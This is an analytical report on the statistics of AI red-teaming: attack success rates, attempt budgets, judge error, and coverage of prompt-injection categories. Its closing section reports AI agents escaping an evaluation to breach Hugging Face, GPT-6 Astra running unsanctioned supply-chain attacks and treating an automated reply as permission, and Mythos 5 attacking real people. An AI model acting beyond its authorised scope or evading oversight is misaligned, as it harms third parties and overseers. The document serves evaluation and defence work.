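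A report can give exact counts and still omit the important number. In the Claude 2 card, Anthropic counted the prompts that drew a harmful response but not the harmful responses themselves. If one harmful response in five was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. Anthropic's figure of 1.2% of prompts is the chance that a prompt draws a harmful response at least once in five tries.

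### What the attempt budget changes

Labs and researchers use "attack success rate" for both kinds of number. Chouldechova and colleagues think the name is misleading because it suggests the share of *attacks* that succeed, when it usually means the share of *goals* that attackers achieve. For example, if an attacker tries 100 times to get instructions for building a phishing website and succeeds once, the goal counts as achieved and the rate leaves out the 99 failures.

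Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2. The new method scored 89% and the established one 31%. But the researchers sampled one response per goal for the established method and 392 for the new one: eight at each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A separate program then chose the most promising of the 392 for the judge. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in *k* independent tries is

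1 − 0.99^*k*.

That is 63% for 100 tries and 98% for 392. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method is better, because the extra tries alone could account for it.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed around 20% at almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the model's output more random. In another test, they asked Llama 2 harmful questions without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. Llama 2 is an old model, so those percentages don't show how current models behave, but the number of tries can affect the measured success rate for any model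 that can answer the same question differently twice.

The missing attempt budget matters a lot for the invented lab. Its 520 failed attacks left an upper bound of 0.57% on the success rate of a single attack. At that rate, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But the lab's announcement that "no attacks succeeded" is also compatible with a model that most people could break in an afternoon, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the announcement alone.

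### Why a reader can't just do the sum

Readers can't always convert a single-try rate into a rate for any number of tries, because the formula for doing so assumes that every goal is equally hard and that the tries don't affect each other.

CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, an article on a site for software developers, gives second-hand results for indirect prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200. If the attempts were independent and the goals equally hard, a 0.7% success rate per attempt would become 75% over 200 attempts, more than four times the reported figure.

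The difference could be explained by some goals being easier to achieve than others. If an attacker has a 10% chance per try of achieving one goal and no chance of achieving nine others, the average success rate per try is 1%. After 100 tries at each goal, the attacker has almost certainly achieved the first goal and none of the others, for a rate of 10%. If all ten goals had a 1% chance instead, the average per try would be the same, but the expected rate after 100 tries would be 63%. The Opus 4.5 figures would fit a model with a 4% chance of failing per try in 17.5% of the scenarios and no chance of failing in the rest.

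Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama 2. At the more random settings, many prompts that had almost never worked occasionally did, while others worked less often than before. The average success rate barely changed, but far more prompts succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

When some goals are easier to achieve than others, the simple formula overstates how often attackers succeed on average. But an attacker who wants the tenth goal, the weakly defended one, will achieve it, so the 10% average far understates their chance of success.

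The formula can be too optimistic when attackers adapt. Wallace and colleagues had an attacking model either make independent attempts or revise its attempts after seeing how earlier ones had gone, with the same number of queries each way. The model succeeded more often when it could revise, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. A test of 100 tries is therefore harder to withstand if the attacker can learn from earlier tries, and readers can't tell whether it could if the lab publishes only the number.

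OpenAI's Astra card reports two attack results that differ widely. On the company's own indirect prompt injections, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its public competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first result cuts the failure rate by a factor of 18 and the second by a factor of about three. The different ways of counting explain only part of the gap, since at the internal failure rate of 0.21%, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be only 3%. The attacks also differ, so neither number is wrong. But if OpenAI had published only one of them, readers would have formed quite different impressions depending on which it chose.

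The documents on GPT-Red also use the term "attack success rate" for more than one measure. In a chart from their experiment on repeated queries, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack works. A chart in the blog post on the same system, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over every attempt. A careful reader can tell the two measures apart only because OpenAI clearly labels how the second chart counts success.

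### Which attacks, against which model

Withholding the prompts can also hide a bias in how they were chosen, which makes a new model look more robust than an old one. OpenAI explains in the Astra card that earlier models do badly on its fixed jailbreak set because attackers wrote those prompts to beat them. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 5% of all possible prompts, and the prompts that beat one are unrelated to those that beat the other. If a lab collects prompts that beat the old model and tries them on both, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 5% of the time, so the new model appears 20 times as robust.

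In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI publicly reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap could come from the choice of prompts, but a reader who has only the two percentages can't tell how much. The adaptive test in the system card is better evidence that Astra has improved, because its attackers respond to the model they are testing and OpenAI did not use those attackers in training.

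Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests. This happens to match Gray Swan's 8.5%, which is the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections works. To a reader who doesn't know the attack design, the two figures look like the same level of risk.

The prompts may also fail to represent the harm they are supposed to test. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreaking study. Models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Yet the study reported as a safety finding that jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category. Undisclosed prompts could just as easily make a model look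 safer than it is. If every prompt is so crude that any recent model would refuse it, the lab learns almost nothing from a clean result.

Readers also need to know whether the attacks targeted the model alone or the model with its safeguards. OpenAI discloses that it ran its Astra jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in production. Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards switched on. Its figures are 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, both with 15 attempts allowed. These figures show that Anthropic's model is four times as resistant only if the two tests also used the same attacks, comparable safeguards and a judge that was equally accurate on both models.

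### What the judge's errors do

Two models can have the same true success rate and still get different scores if the judge makes different mistakes about each. Let α be the true success rate. Let *t* be the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate that the lab will report, on average, is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The measured success rate averages 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. Their figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes against the first model and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. For the second model, those rates are 90% and 30%. A lab could therefore truthfully state that its judge is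 80% accurate on both models and still report success rates 14 percentage points apart for two equally safe models.

Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook its unusual way of responding safely for a harmful answer, a problem that was rare with other models. Some jailbreaks also make a model produce confused text that judges score as a successful attack.

The judge alone can also produce a clean result. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues on one jailbreaking method. The phrase-matching judge that comes with AdvBench gave the method a success rate of zero against every model. Another judge gave the same method rates as high as 43% even for GPT models. Mei and colleagues designed the second judge themselves, so it isn't neutral, but a reader who saw only the zeros would have no reason to suspect a problem.

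A lab can easily fix this omission by publishing *t* and *f* for each model. A reader can then subtract *f* from the reported rate and divide by *t* − *f* to estimate α. For the two models above, that gives (46 − 16)/60 and (60 − 30)/60, which are both 50%. The lab can publish these two numbers without revealing any attack, but it first has to measure them by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions on each model.

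Chouldechova and colleagues found that many published studies define attack success ambiguously and release code that doesn't show how it was calculated. The researchers had to run new experiments for their own paper because reanalysing old logs wasn't enough. A lab may likewise be unable to recompute its results under a different definition unless it has kept detailed records of every attempt.

### What the attacker knew

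The GPT-Red paper shows how much an attacker's access matters. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 prompt-injection scenarios from a public competition. When it had to write a single attack, it did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could try attacks on the target and watch the results. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to attack this way, did better still. OpenAI says in the blog post that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

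The post doesn't say how many tries either side had, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from skill. In a fairer comparison, which only the paper reports, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 equal numbers of queries, and GPT-Red still did better.

When a lab doesn't disclose how much access its attackers had, its results can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. GPT-Red sometimes sees the target's entire response to an attack, and often sees how likely the target was to choose each word. Few outside attackers would have all that information, so a high success rate might overstate the danger they pose. A low success rate might understate the danger if it comes from a human tester who gets one blind attempt, since a patient criminal would have more to work with.

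GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. On the real machine, it achieved all three of its objectives: cutting an expensive item to the minimum price of 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. Even without seeing the attack, a reader can infer that the agent was vulnerable, at least to an attacker with a good simulation to practise on.

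### Why secrecy hurts a clean result more

As the vending machine example shows, a successful attack proves that a system can be broken, whatever the method, but a failed attack might be the result of a poor method.

The safecrackers described earlier open 90% of bad vaults and 10% of sound ones, so one failed attempt divides the odds that a vault is bad by nine. If the bank won't say who it hired, a reader might think there is an even chance that it hired a team that never opens anything. That reader would expect a bad vault to stay shut 55% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, so a failed attempt would divide the odds by only 1.7.

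If the team opens the vault, the reader's doubt makes no difference. The useless team can't open anything, so the bank must have hired the good one, and success multiplies the odds that the vault is bad by nine, exactly as it would if the bank had named the team. In general, let *w* be the reader's probability that the test was a capable one. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a capable test breaks an unacceptable model and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the alternative is a test that never finds anything, the likelihood ratios are

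(1 − *wq*₁) / (1 − *wq*₀) for a clean result, and *q*₁ / *q*₀ for a failure of the model.

The second ratio does not depend on the reader's trust, *w*. In the first, a little distrust sharply limits how far the reader can lower the odds. A reader who is 90% sure that the test was capable can divide the odds by 4.8, about half of what full knowledge would allow. One who is 10% sure can divide them by only 1.1.

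The asymmetry has limits, because secrecy could hide not only a useless test but also an attacker with powers that nobody outside the lab would ever have. Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem in training, because an attacking model can "cheat" by changing parts of a task that a real attacker couldn't touch. They let GPT-Red alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and they give it no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. If a secret test had no such rules, its attacker might break good and bad models equally often. Suppose a reader thinks the vault team is equally likely to be the good one or a team that was given a key to 90% of all vaults. A successful break-in then multiplies the odds that the vault is bad by only 1.8.

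A reproduced failure therefore shows that a model can produce a harmful output, as long as the reader trusts that the output was real and harmful. It doesn't show whether ordinary attackers could get that output, or how often. One failure in 50 attempts is a very different finding from one in 50,000, and readers can't tell which they are looking at if the lab withholds the number of attempts. To judge how often a model fails, readers need the attack details behind a failure almost as much as those behind a clean result.

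### Can a good track record fill the gap?

A lab might reply that readers don't need to know its methods because they know its record. A lab whose red team has found serious flaws for years has earned some trust. In the formula above, a good record raises *w*, the reader's confidence that the test was capable. If that confidence rises from 50% to 90%, a clean result divides the odds by 4.8 instead of 1.7.

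A lab's track record supports a new clean result only if its earlier clean results turned out to be right. A history of finding flaws isn't enough, since a team that breaks nearly everything provides little reassurance when it fails. Most labs have few confirmed clean results, because they release only a few major models a year. If a lab's last five clean results all held up, the rule behind the 0.57% bound gives an upper limit of 45% on the chance that its next one is wrong. With ten, the limit is still 26%. Both limits assume that someone would have noticed a wrong result, but misuse of a chat assistant may never come to light.

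OpenAI reports in its GPT-Red post that the finished attacker could break nearly every model it faced, even production models OpenAI had already released, up to and including GPT-5.5. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new kind of direct prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed it. But OpenAI found this attack itself, reported it and reduced its success rate to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good reason to trust OpenAI's present attackers more than its past ones, though it doesn't show that they find every serious attack.

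A test record also applies only to the attack method used, and methods change. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks. Against Gray Swan's indirect prompt injections, the same model failed at least once in 15 attempts 27% of the time. The results don't contradict each other, because Gray Swan's attacks were of a different kind and had a larger budget, but a reader could not have inferred from the first result that OpenAI had prompt injection under control.

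A lab's track record could be much stronger evidence if the lab had once published its whole procedure, with results on known good and bad models, and then stated that it had used the same procedure again. Readers could then apply what they knew about the old test to the new one without seeing the new prompts. OpenAI's regression tests, which check that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, have some of this continuity. But these are the tests a new model is most likely to pass, because its developers already know what is in them.

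## How does the range of attack categories tested change the conclusion?

If a model resists nine kinds of attack but not a tenth, an attacker who finds this out will use the tenth. Security researchers therefore judge a model's robustness by its worst case.

### The weakest category

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, a paper on automated testing for prompt injection, express the point as an inequality. Let *A* be the set of all attack categories and *T* the set that an evaluation tries. Let *R*(*c*) be the model's survival in category *c*, meaning the share of scenarios in which it holds out against the best possible attacker who uses only that category. Then

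min *R*(*c*) over *T* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *A*.

A model's lowest robustness across the attack categories tested can't be lower than its lowest robustness across all the categories that exist. Adding a category to the test can lower the tested minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The two minimums are equal only if the test includes the category where the model is least robust, or one tied with it.

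Suppose a lab tests four attack categories and its model survives in 98%, 95%, 92% and 90% of scenarios. The lab can truthfully report a worst result of 90%, even if the true worst case is 55% in a fifth category it never tested. Reporting an average would hide most of the problem even if the lab tested the fifth category, because the average would fall only from 94% to 86%.

An attacker who can switch categories may do even better. Survival stays at 55% if the fifth category breaks every scenario that the others break, but falls to 30% if no two categories break the same scenario.

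The inequality concerns true survival rates, but measured rates can be too high or too low. No red team is the best possible attacker, so measured survival tends to be too high even in the categories tested. Small samples can make the worst category look worse than it is. If a model's true survival rate is 95% in each of ten categories, and the lab tries 20 independent scenarios in each, there is a 54% chance that at least one category shows survival of 85% or less. A lab that finds one bad category after testing many categories with few attempts in each should retest that category with new attempts.

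Researchers who attack image classifiers found a gap between average and worst-case performance earlier. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a 23.5-point gap between the two on leading models. It also describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tried nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. Against the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average had improved. Those percentages may not carry over to language models, but an average across attacks can still hide a much worse result on one of them.

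### Breadth or depth

A lab with a fixed number of attempts has to choose between testing more categories and making more attempts in each one. Suppose a published list names 26 attack categories, and the hypothetical lab's model is weak in only one of them, but the lab doesn't know which. The table shows three ways to divide the lab's 520 attempts. The upper bounds use the same zero-event formula as before and assume independent attempts and an accurate judge.

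| Categories tried | Attempts in each | Upper bound for each category if nothing succeeds | Chance of finding a weakness that works 1 time in 5 | Chance of finding one that works 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 130 | 2.3% | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 52 | 5.6% | 38% | 16% |
| 26 | 20 | 14% | 99% | 18% |

The evaluation puts no upper bound on the success rate of attacks in categories the lab didn't try. Those attacks could work every time, and the lab would still get a clean result.

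The widest test gives the weakest bound for each category but has the best chance of finding the flaw. The narrow test would almost certainly catch a weakness that works 1 time in 5 if it covered the right category, but the chance that it did is only 4 in 26. The choice of plan hardly matters for a weakness that works 1 time in 1,000, because all three plans have about a 2% chance of finding it.

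Testing fewer categories in more depth is better when the lab has good evidence of where the weakness is. If there is an 80% chance that it is in one of the four categories the narrow test covers, that test finds a weakness that 1 in 100 attempts exposes 58% of the time, compared with 18% for the widest test. Depth also matters when attacks need refinement. The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an adaptive attacker may fail 50 times while learning what works, and a test that stops after 20 attempts would miss the eventual success.

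One advantage of the narrow test is that its 2.3% bound applies to the category where the model is weakest, as well as to each of the four categories separately. If attacks in any category succeeded more than 2.3% of the time, the lab would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks, however well the model did in the other three.

### A limit that more attempts can't move

Kaur's likelihood ratio, the chance that an unacceptable model passes divided by the chance that an acceptable one does, shows how much the missing categories cost. Let *v* be the probability that an unacceptable model's weakness lies in a category the lab tested. Give the lab a perfect test, which always finds a weakness in those categories and never fails an acceptable model. An unacceptable model then passes only when its weakness lies elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio is

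1 − *v*.

If a lab tests four of 26 categories, and all 26 are equally likely to hold the weakness, the ratio is 0.85. A reader who began with a 50% probability that the model is unacceptable would lower it to 46%, whether the lab made 520 attempts or 520 million. The ratio of 0.01 that Kaur's regulator wants would require *v* to be at least 99%. A lab can raise *v* by testing more categories or by giving reasons why the untested ones can't cause serious harm in the model's planned use.

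The categories shouldn't all count as equally likely to contain a weakness. If a lab tests the ones it considers most dangerous, that is a good reason to raise *v*. But labs also train their models against the attacks they know, so a weakness that survives training may be more likely to lie in a category they didn't test.

Damianakis and Psounis cite two cases in which narrow training made another weakness worse. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on automated attacks that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The other case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which disclosed that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the chat. A lab that tested only injections in tool results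 would have recorded an improvement.

### What counts as coverage

Coverage is the share of known attack categories that an evaluation tried, so measuring it requires a list of categories. Damianakis and Psounis use PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections that they proposed in an earlier paper. The version they use has six classes, which correspond to attack categories here, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classes include social engineering and obfuscation. PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. It leaves out where the attacker puts the text and what the attacker wants, because mixing these together could count one attack several times.

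The testing program AutoPI uses a language model to try every sub-technique on each scenario and then rework the attempts that failed. It normally stops at the first success. The program needs no access to the target model's internal workings, so outsiders can run it on commercial models.

Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage differently from the definition above, as the share of classes or techniques that produced at least one *successful* injection. This is sensible for comparing attackers on a model that breaks often, but useless when a test finds no successful injections, because the figure is zero whether the lab tried one class or all six.

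*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. Its formula counts a category as covered when at least one prompt produces a response that scores above a threshold for harm. The search must reach a minimum level of coverage, which is impossible if too many categories yield no such response. The six categories are also kinds of harm, such as leaking data or misusing tools. With the same number of queries, the program covered all six categories and found 47 confirmed failures in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12. "Full category coverage" is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the program tried every kind of attack.

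Success-based coverage becomes useful for a readiness claim when a lab measures it on a positive control, a model known to be unsafe. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI produced successful injections in all six classes and with 31 of the 34 techniques. If it later fails against a stronger model, a reader can be fairly confident that it was at least able to make those 31 techniques work. Its failure with the other three is much weaker evidence that the stronger model resists them. A lab could publish both the categories it tried on the new model and those where the same attackers had succeeded on the control.

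Counting attack categories also requires deciding which category each attack belongs to. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text in three separate calls, and generally counted a label if at least two calls agreed. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, agreement averaged 0.96 for classes and 0.84 for sub-techniques, so the class counts are more reliable than the sub-technique counts.

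### Success rates that hide narrow searches

Experiments with AutoPI can show the trade-off between breadth and depth because its attempts can be divided in different ways. Damianakis and Psounis ran it against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. AutoPI had up to 529 attempts at each of about 950 scenarios. It broke 67.0% of them using 20 techniques when it kept refining the benchmark's own attack template, and 42.9% using 31 techniques when it worked through the whole taxonomy.

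The first strategy is the tougher test for estimating how often this model breaks, but 99% of its successes kept a technique from the original template. Another attacker, Climbing the Hill, which was trained in advance, broke 84.1% of the scenarios with the same amount of computing, and over 99% of its successes relied at least partly on a claim of authority. A developer who taught the model to resist such claims might see the success rate drop sharply without learning whether other techniques still worked.

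He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, a study mostly by researchers at Google, found an even wider split. Their program looks for prompt-injection vulnerabilities in agents, and they count two vulnerabilities as distinct if they differ in the harmful consequence, the method of injection or the place where the injected text appears. They ran the program on AgentDojo in three ways:

| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
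|---|---|---|
| Refining promising attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Looking for new ones only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both together | 52.4% | 96 |

A lab that judged its red team by success rate would choose refinement (45.5%) over exploration (40.0%) and find less than a third as many vulnerabilities. The exact ratio depends on how finely the researchers divide vulnerabilities, since one method that works in two places counts twice. Even so, the lab could not infer this gap from the success rates.

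The choice of measure also affects which defence looks best. With no added defence, 52.4% of ASPIRE's attack tests succeeded. A detector called PI-Guard reduced that to 42.0%, and another defence, MELON, reduced it to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out from ASPIRE's results that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with PI-Guard's 12.5%. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

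He and colleagues also ran three other automated attackers against the same Gemini 3.7 Flash agents. None succeeded more than 0.7% of the time, and most scored zero. A lab that had relied on one of them would have found almost no successful attacks on agents that ASPIRE broke in about half its tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other attackers were given fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE also wrote the user's harmless request and chose which consequence to aim for. A real attacker can choose the consequence but usually not the user's request. The near-zero scores are still a warning, because the three attackers did much better on older models, so their developers had good reason to think they worked.

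### The Gemini result

One result suggests that letting an attacker use any category is not enough to test them all. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios. It resisted in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker could use just one technique, a type of what PIAtlas calls structural spoofing. They take the figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

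The general attacker could also use that technique. An ideal attacker with more options would do at least as well as one with fewer, so the 60% figure partly measures how well the general attacker searched. Damianakis and Psounis don't say how many attempts the restricted attacker had, and extra attempts could explain some of the gap. If both attackers had the same number, a lab that ran only the general test would have overstated the model's survival rate by at least 24 percentage points, even though its rules excluded no category of attack.

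The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's claim that Argon significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash, previously Google's most resistant model, on all the prompt-injection tests. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, gives Google's figure that Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases. That rate is low, but a single figure can't show whether the failures are concentrated in certain attack categories. If they all came from one category, the failure rate in that category would be 7% if it made up a tenth of the test, and 35% if it made up a fiftieth.

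### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Many published tests cover only some of the known attack categories. Damianakis and Psounis report in their PIAtlas work that the benchmarks usually used to evaluate agent defences contain only two to four of the six attack classes in their taxonomy. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were far more common in attacks on a live defence than in the curated collections. They designed the taxonomy and counted the classes themselves, so an independent count would be useful. If they are right, a clean result on one of these benchmarks leaves the success rate of attacks in at least two classes unknown.

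A test can also include a category of attack but make little effort at it. Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Damianakis and Psounis report that once the attackers adapted to each defence, most failed more than 90% of the time. This is mainly evidence about the depth of testing within a category. The survival rate in the inequality assumes the best possible attacker, and a fixed list of old attacks is a poor substitute for one.

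Adapting doesn't always help the attacker. Shi and 13 co-authors (2025) describe how Google DeepMind continuously tests Gemini with a suite of adaptive attacks. With Gemini 2.0, according to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases but not in the other eight. The length of the conversation matters too. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that adding multi-message attacks to single-message tests changed the ranking of closed models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that simple tests fall short.

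### Evidence in the labs' favour

Some models hold up against a broad test. Damianakis and Psounis ran the adaptive attacker AutoPI against Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 529 attempts at each, and it succeeded in six (6.2%). No other adaptive attacker they tried succeeded in more than five. The benchmark's fixed template had already succeeded in four, so AutoPI's long search through all six attack classes added only two. With 97 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%, but this result is much better evidence of robustness than a clean result on the template alone.

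AutoPI's six successes against Haiku covered five of the six classes, but one text can combine several classes, and the benchmark's template alone accounts for three. The result therefore doesn't mean that Haiku has five separate weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis didn't test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per scenario with four attackers would have cost too much.

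Test attackers also tend to have more information than real ones. AutoPI has access to the task the user gave the agent, gets feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, and can try hundreds of times. Damianakis and Psounis call this deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know so much about their target and risk discovery each time they fail. They say their rates don't estimate the danger in ordinary use or limit what other kinds of attacker could achieve. A lab can reasonably treat such a test as harsh in the categories it tries, but the attacker's extra information provides no evidence about categories the test left out.

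Safeguards outside the model may catch attacks that the model misses. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages and emails before the agent acts on them, a second AI system that reviews proposed actions, and fixed rules that limit which addresses the agent can contact. Google says it uses fixed rules because no detector catches every injection.

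A detector can be weak against particular categories of attack. If it stops 99% of attacks in nine categories and none in the tenth, it stops 89% on average when the categories are equally common, but almost none once attackers switch to the tenth. A fixed rule, such as one that stops the agent from sending data to unknown addresses, works however the attacker words the injection. Such rules are a lab's best protection against untested categories, though each one blocks only certain consequences of an attack.

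Damianakis and Psounis tried three defences built around the model in this way, named Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. In each of 351 scenarios, they replayed one attack that had already beaten the unprotected Qwen model there. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, depending on the defence, but the defences also reduced the agents' ability to do their ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. They did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

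### Categories missing from the list

Even a test that covers every listed category can miss an attack, because the list is incomplete. Damianakis and Psounis expect PIAtlas to grow as researchers catalogue new techniques, and another taxonomy would give different coverage figures for the same test. AutoPI works only with text, and the benchmark determines where the injection goes. Unlisted categories do turn up in practice, as when OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered a kind of direct prompt injection that the company's earlier tests had missed.

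Real attacks also mix techniques. The median attack template in the PIAtlas collection combines three techniques from two classes, while each AutoPI attack is meant to use one sub-technique. The 34 techniques make 561 possible pairs and 5,984 sets of three, so the invented lab's 520 attempts wouldn't be enough to try every pair once. Many combinations are probably redundant or pointless, and a lab doesn't need to try them all, but testing all 34 techniques separately doesn't show that the model resists them together.

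Coverage figures are still useful. A lab that reports testing 26 out of 26 categories has ruled out far more than one that reports testing four, provided it also gives the number of attempts in each category and names the version of the list. But 100% coverage means only that the lab tested every category on that list.

### A narrower claim

The invented lab's announcement that its model is ready for release covers more than the four attack categories it tested. Its evidence could support the narrower claim that, in each of four named categories, none of 130 attempts succeeded. That gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate in each category, if the attempts were independent and the judge was accurate. The lab did not test the other 22 categories on the list, or combinations of the four.

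Damianakis and Psounis similarly recommend that research papers report results for each class of attack alongside the overall success rate, so that readers can see which techniques a claim of robustness rests on. ASPIRE's output has a useful format, which sorts possible attacks into those that worked, partly worked, failed or have not been tried. He and colleagues don't treat a failed attempt as proof of security. A lab that used the same four labels would find it hard to imply that its model is safe against attacks nobody has tried.

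If a lab limits its claim to the attack categories it tested, it needs some other reason to think the risk from each untested category is acceptable before it releases the model. It might have a fixed rule that prevents the harmful consequence, or it might leave out the feature that exposes the model to the attack. For example, an office assistant that was tested against instructions planted in emails but not in attached files could be released with attachments switched off. A lab can't remove exposure to social engineering this way, because a chat assistant has to read what users write, including attempts to persuade it. The lab has to test that category, rely on safeguards outside the model, or admit that its claim of readiness doesn't cover social engineering.

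## Do outside testers find what a lab's own team misses?

Outside testers have found serious flaws in systems that labs had already tested. They have also confirmed labs' findings, and a lab's own attacker sometimes does better than they do, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did at prompt injection. Too few cases have been published to say how often outsiders find something new. In most of those cases, besides being independent, the outsiders outnumbered the lab's team or had different skills.

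### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on that breach. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier prize in nearby systems that they had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is part of the evidence for OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol.

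The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ranked the models in the opposite order when it tested Astra before release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The researchers measured how often a model turned to a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that the target relies on. The software's maintainers had no part in the exercise. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

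AISI could read all of Astra's written reasoning. It switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks, and it says they would probably have stopped much of this behaviour. Their absence doesn't explain the disagreement with OpenAI, which also ran its test without cyber safeguards.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. AISI had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. Even if each scenario's five runs count as one observation, the gap between Astra and Sol is more than four standard errors. Ten of the scenarios had led Astra out of scope most often in early testing, which could make Astra look worse than Sol. But if the 29.2% includes those ten, the rate would still be about 27% without them.

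AISI told the model writing the scenarios which situations were likely to produce the behaviour, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra acted against out-of-scope targets in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in these scenarios, while the older models never asked. In 44% of runs, Astra treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

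Souly and colleagues think the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A model that attacks only when it correctly believes nothing is real would be much less dangerous, but models can be wrong about this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during one of AISI's own evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people while calling them "personas".

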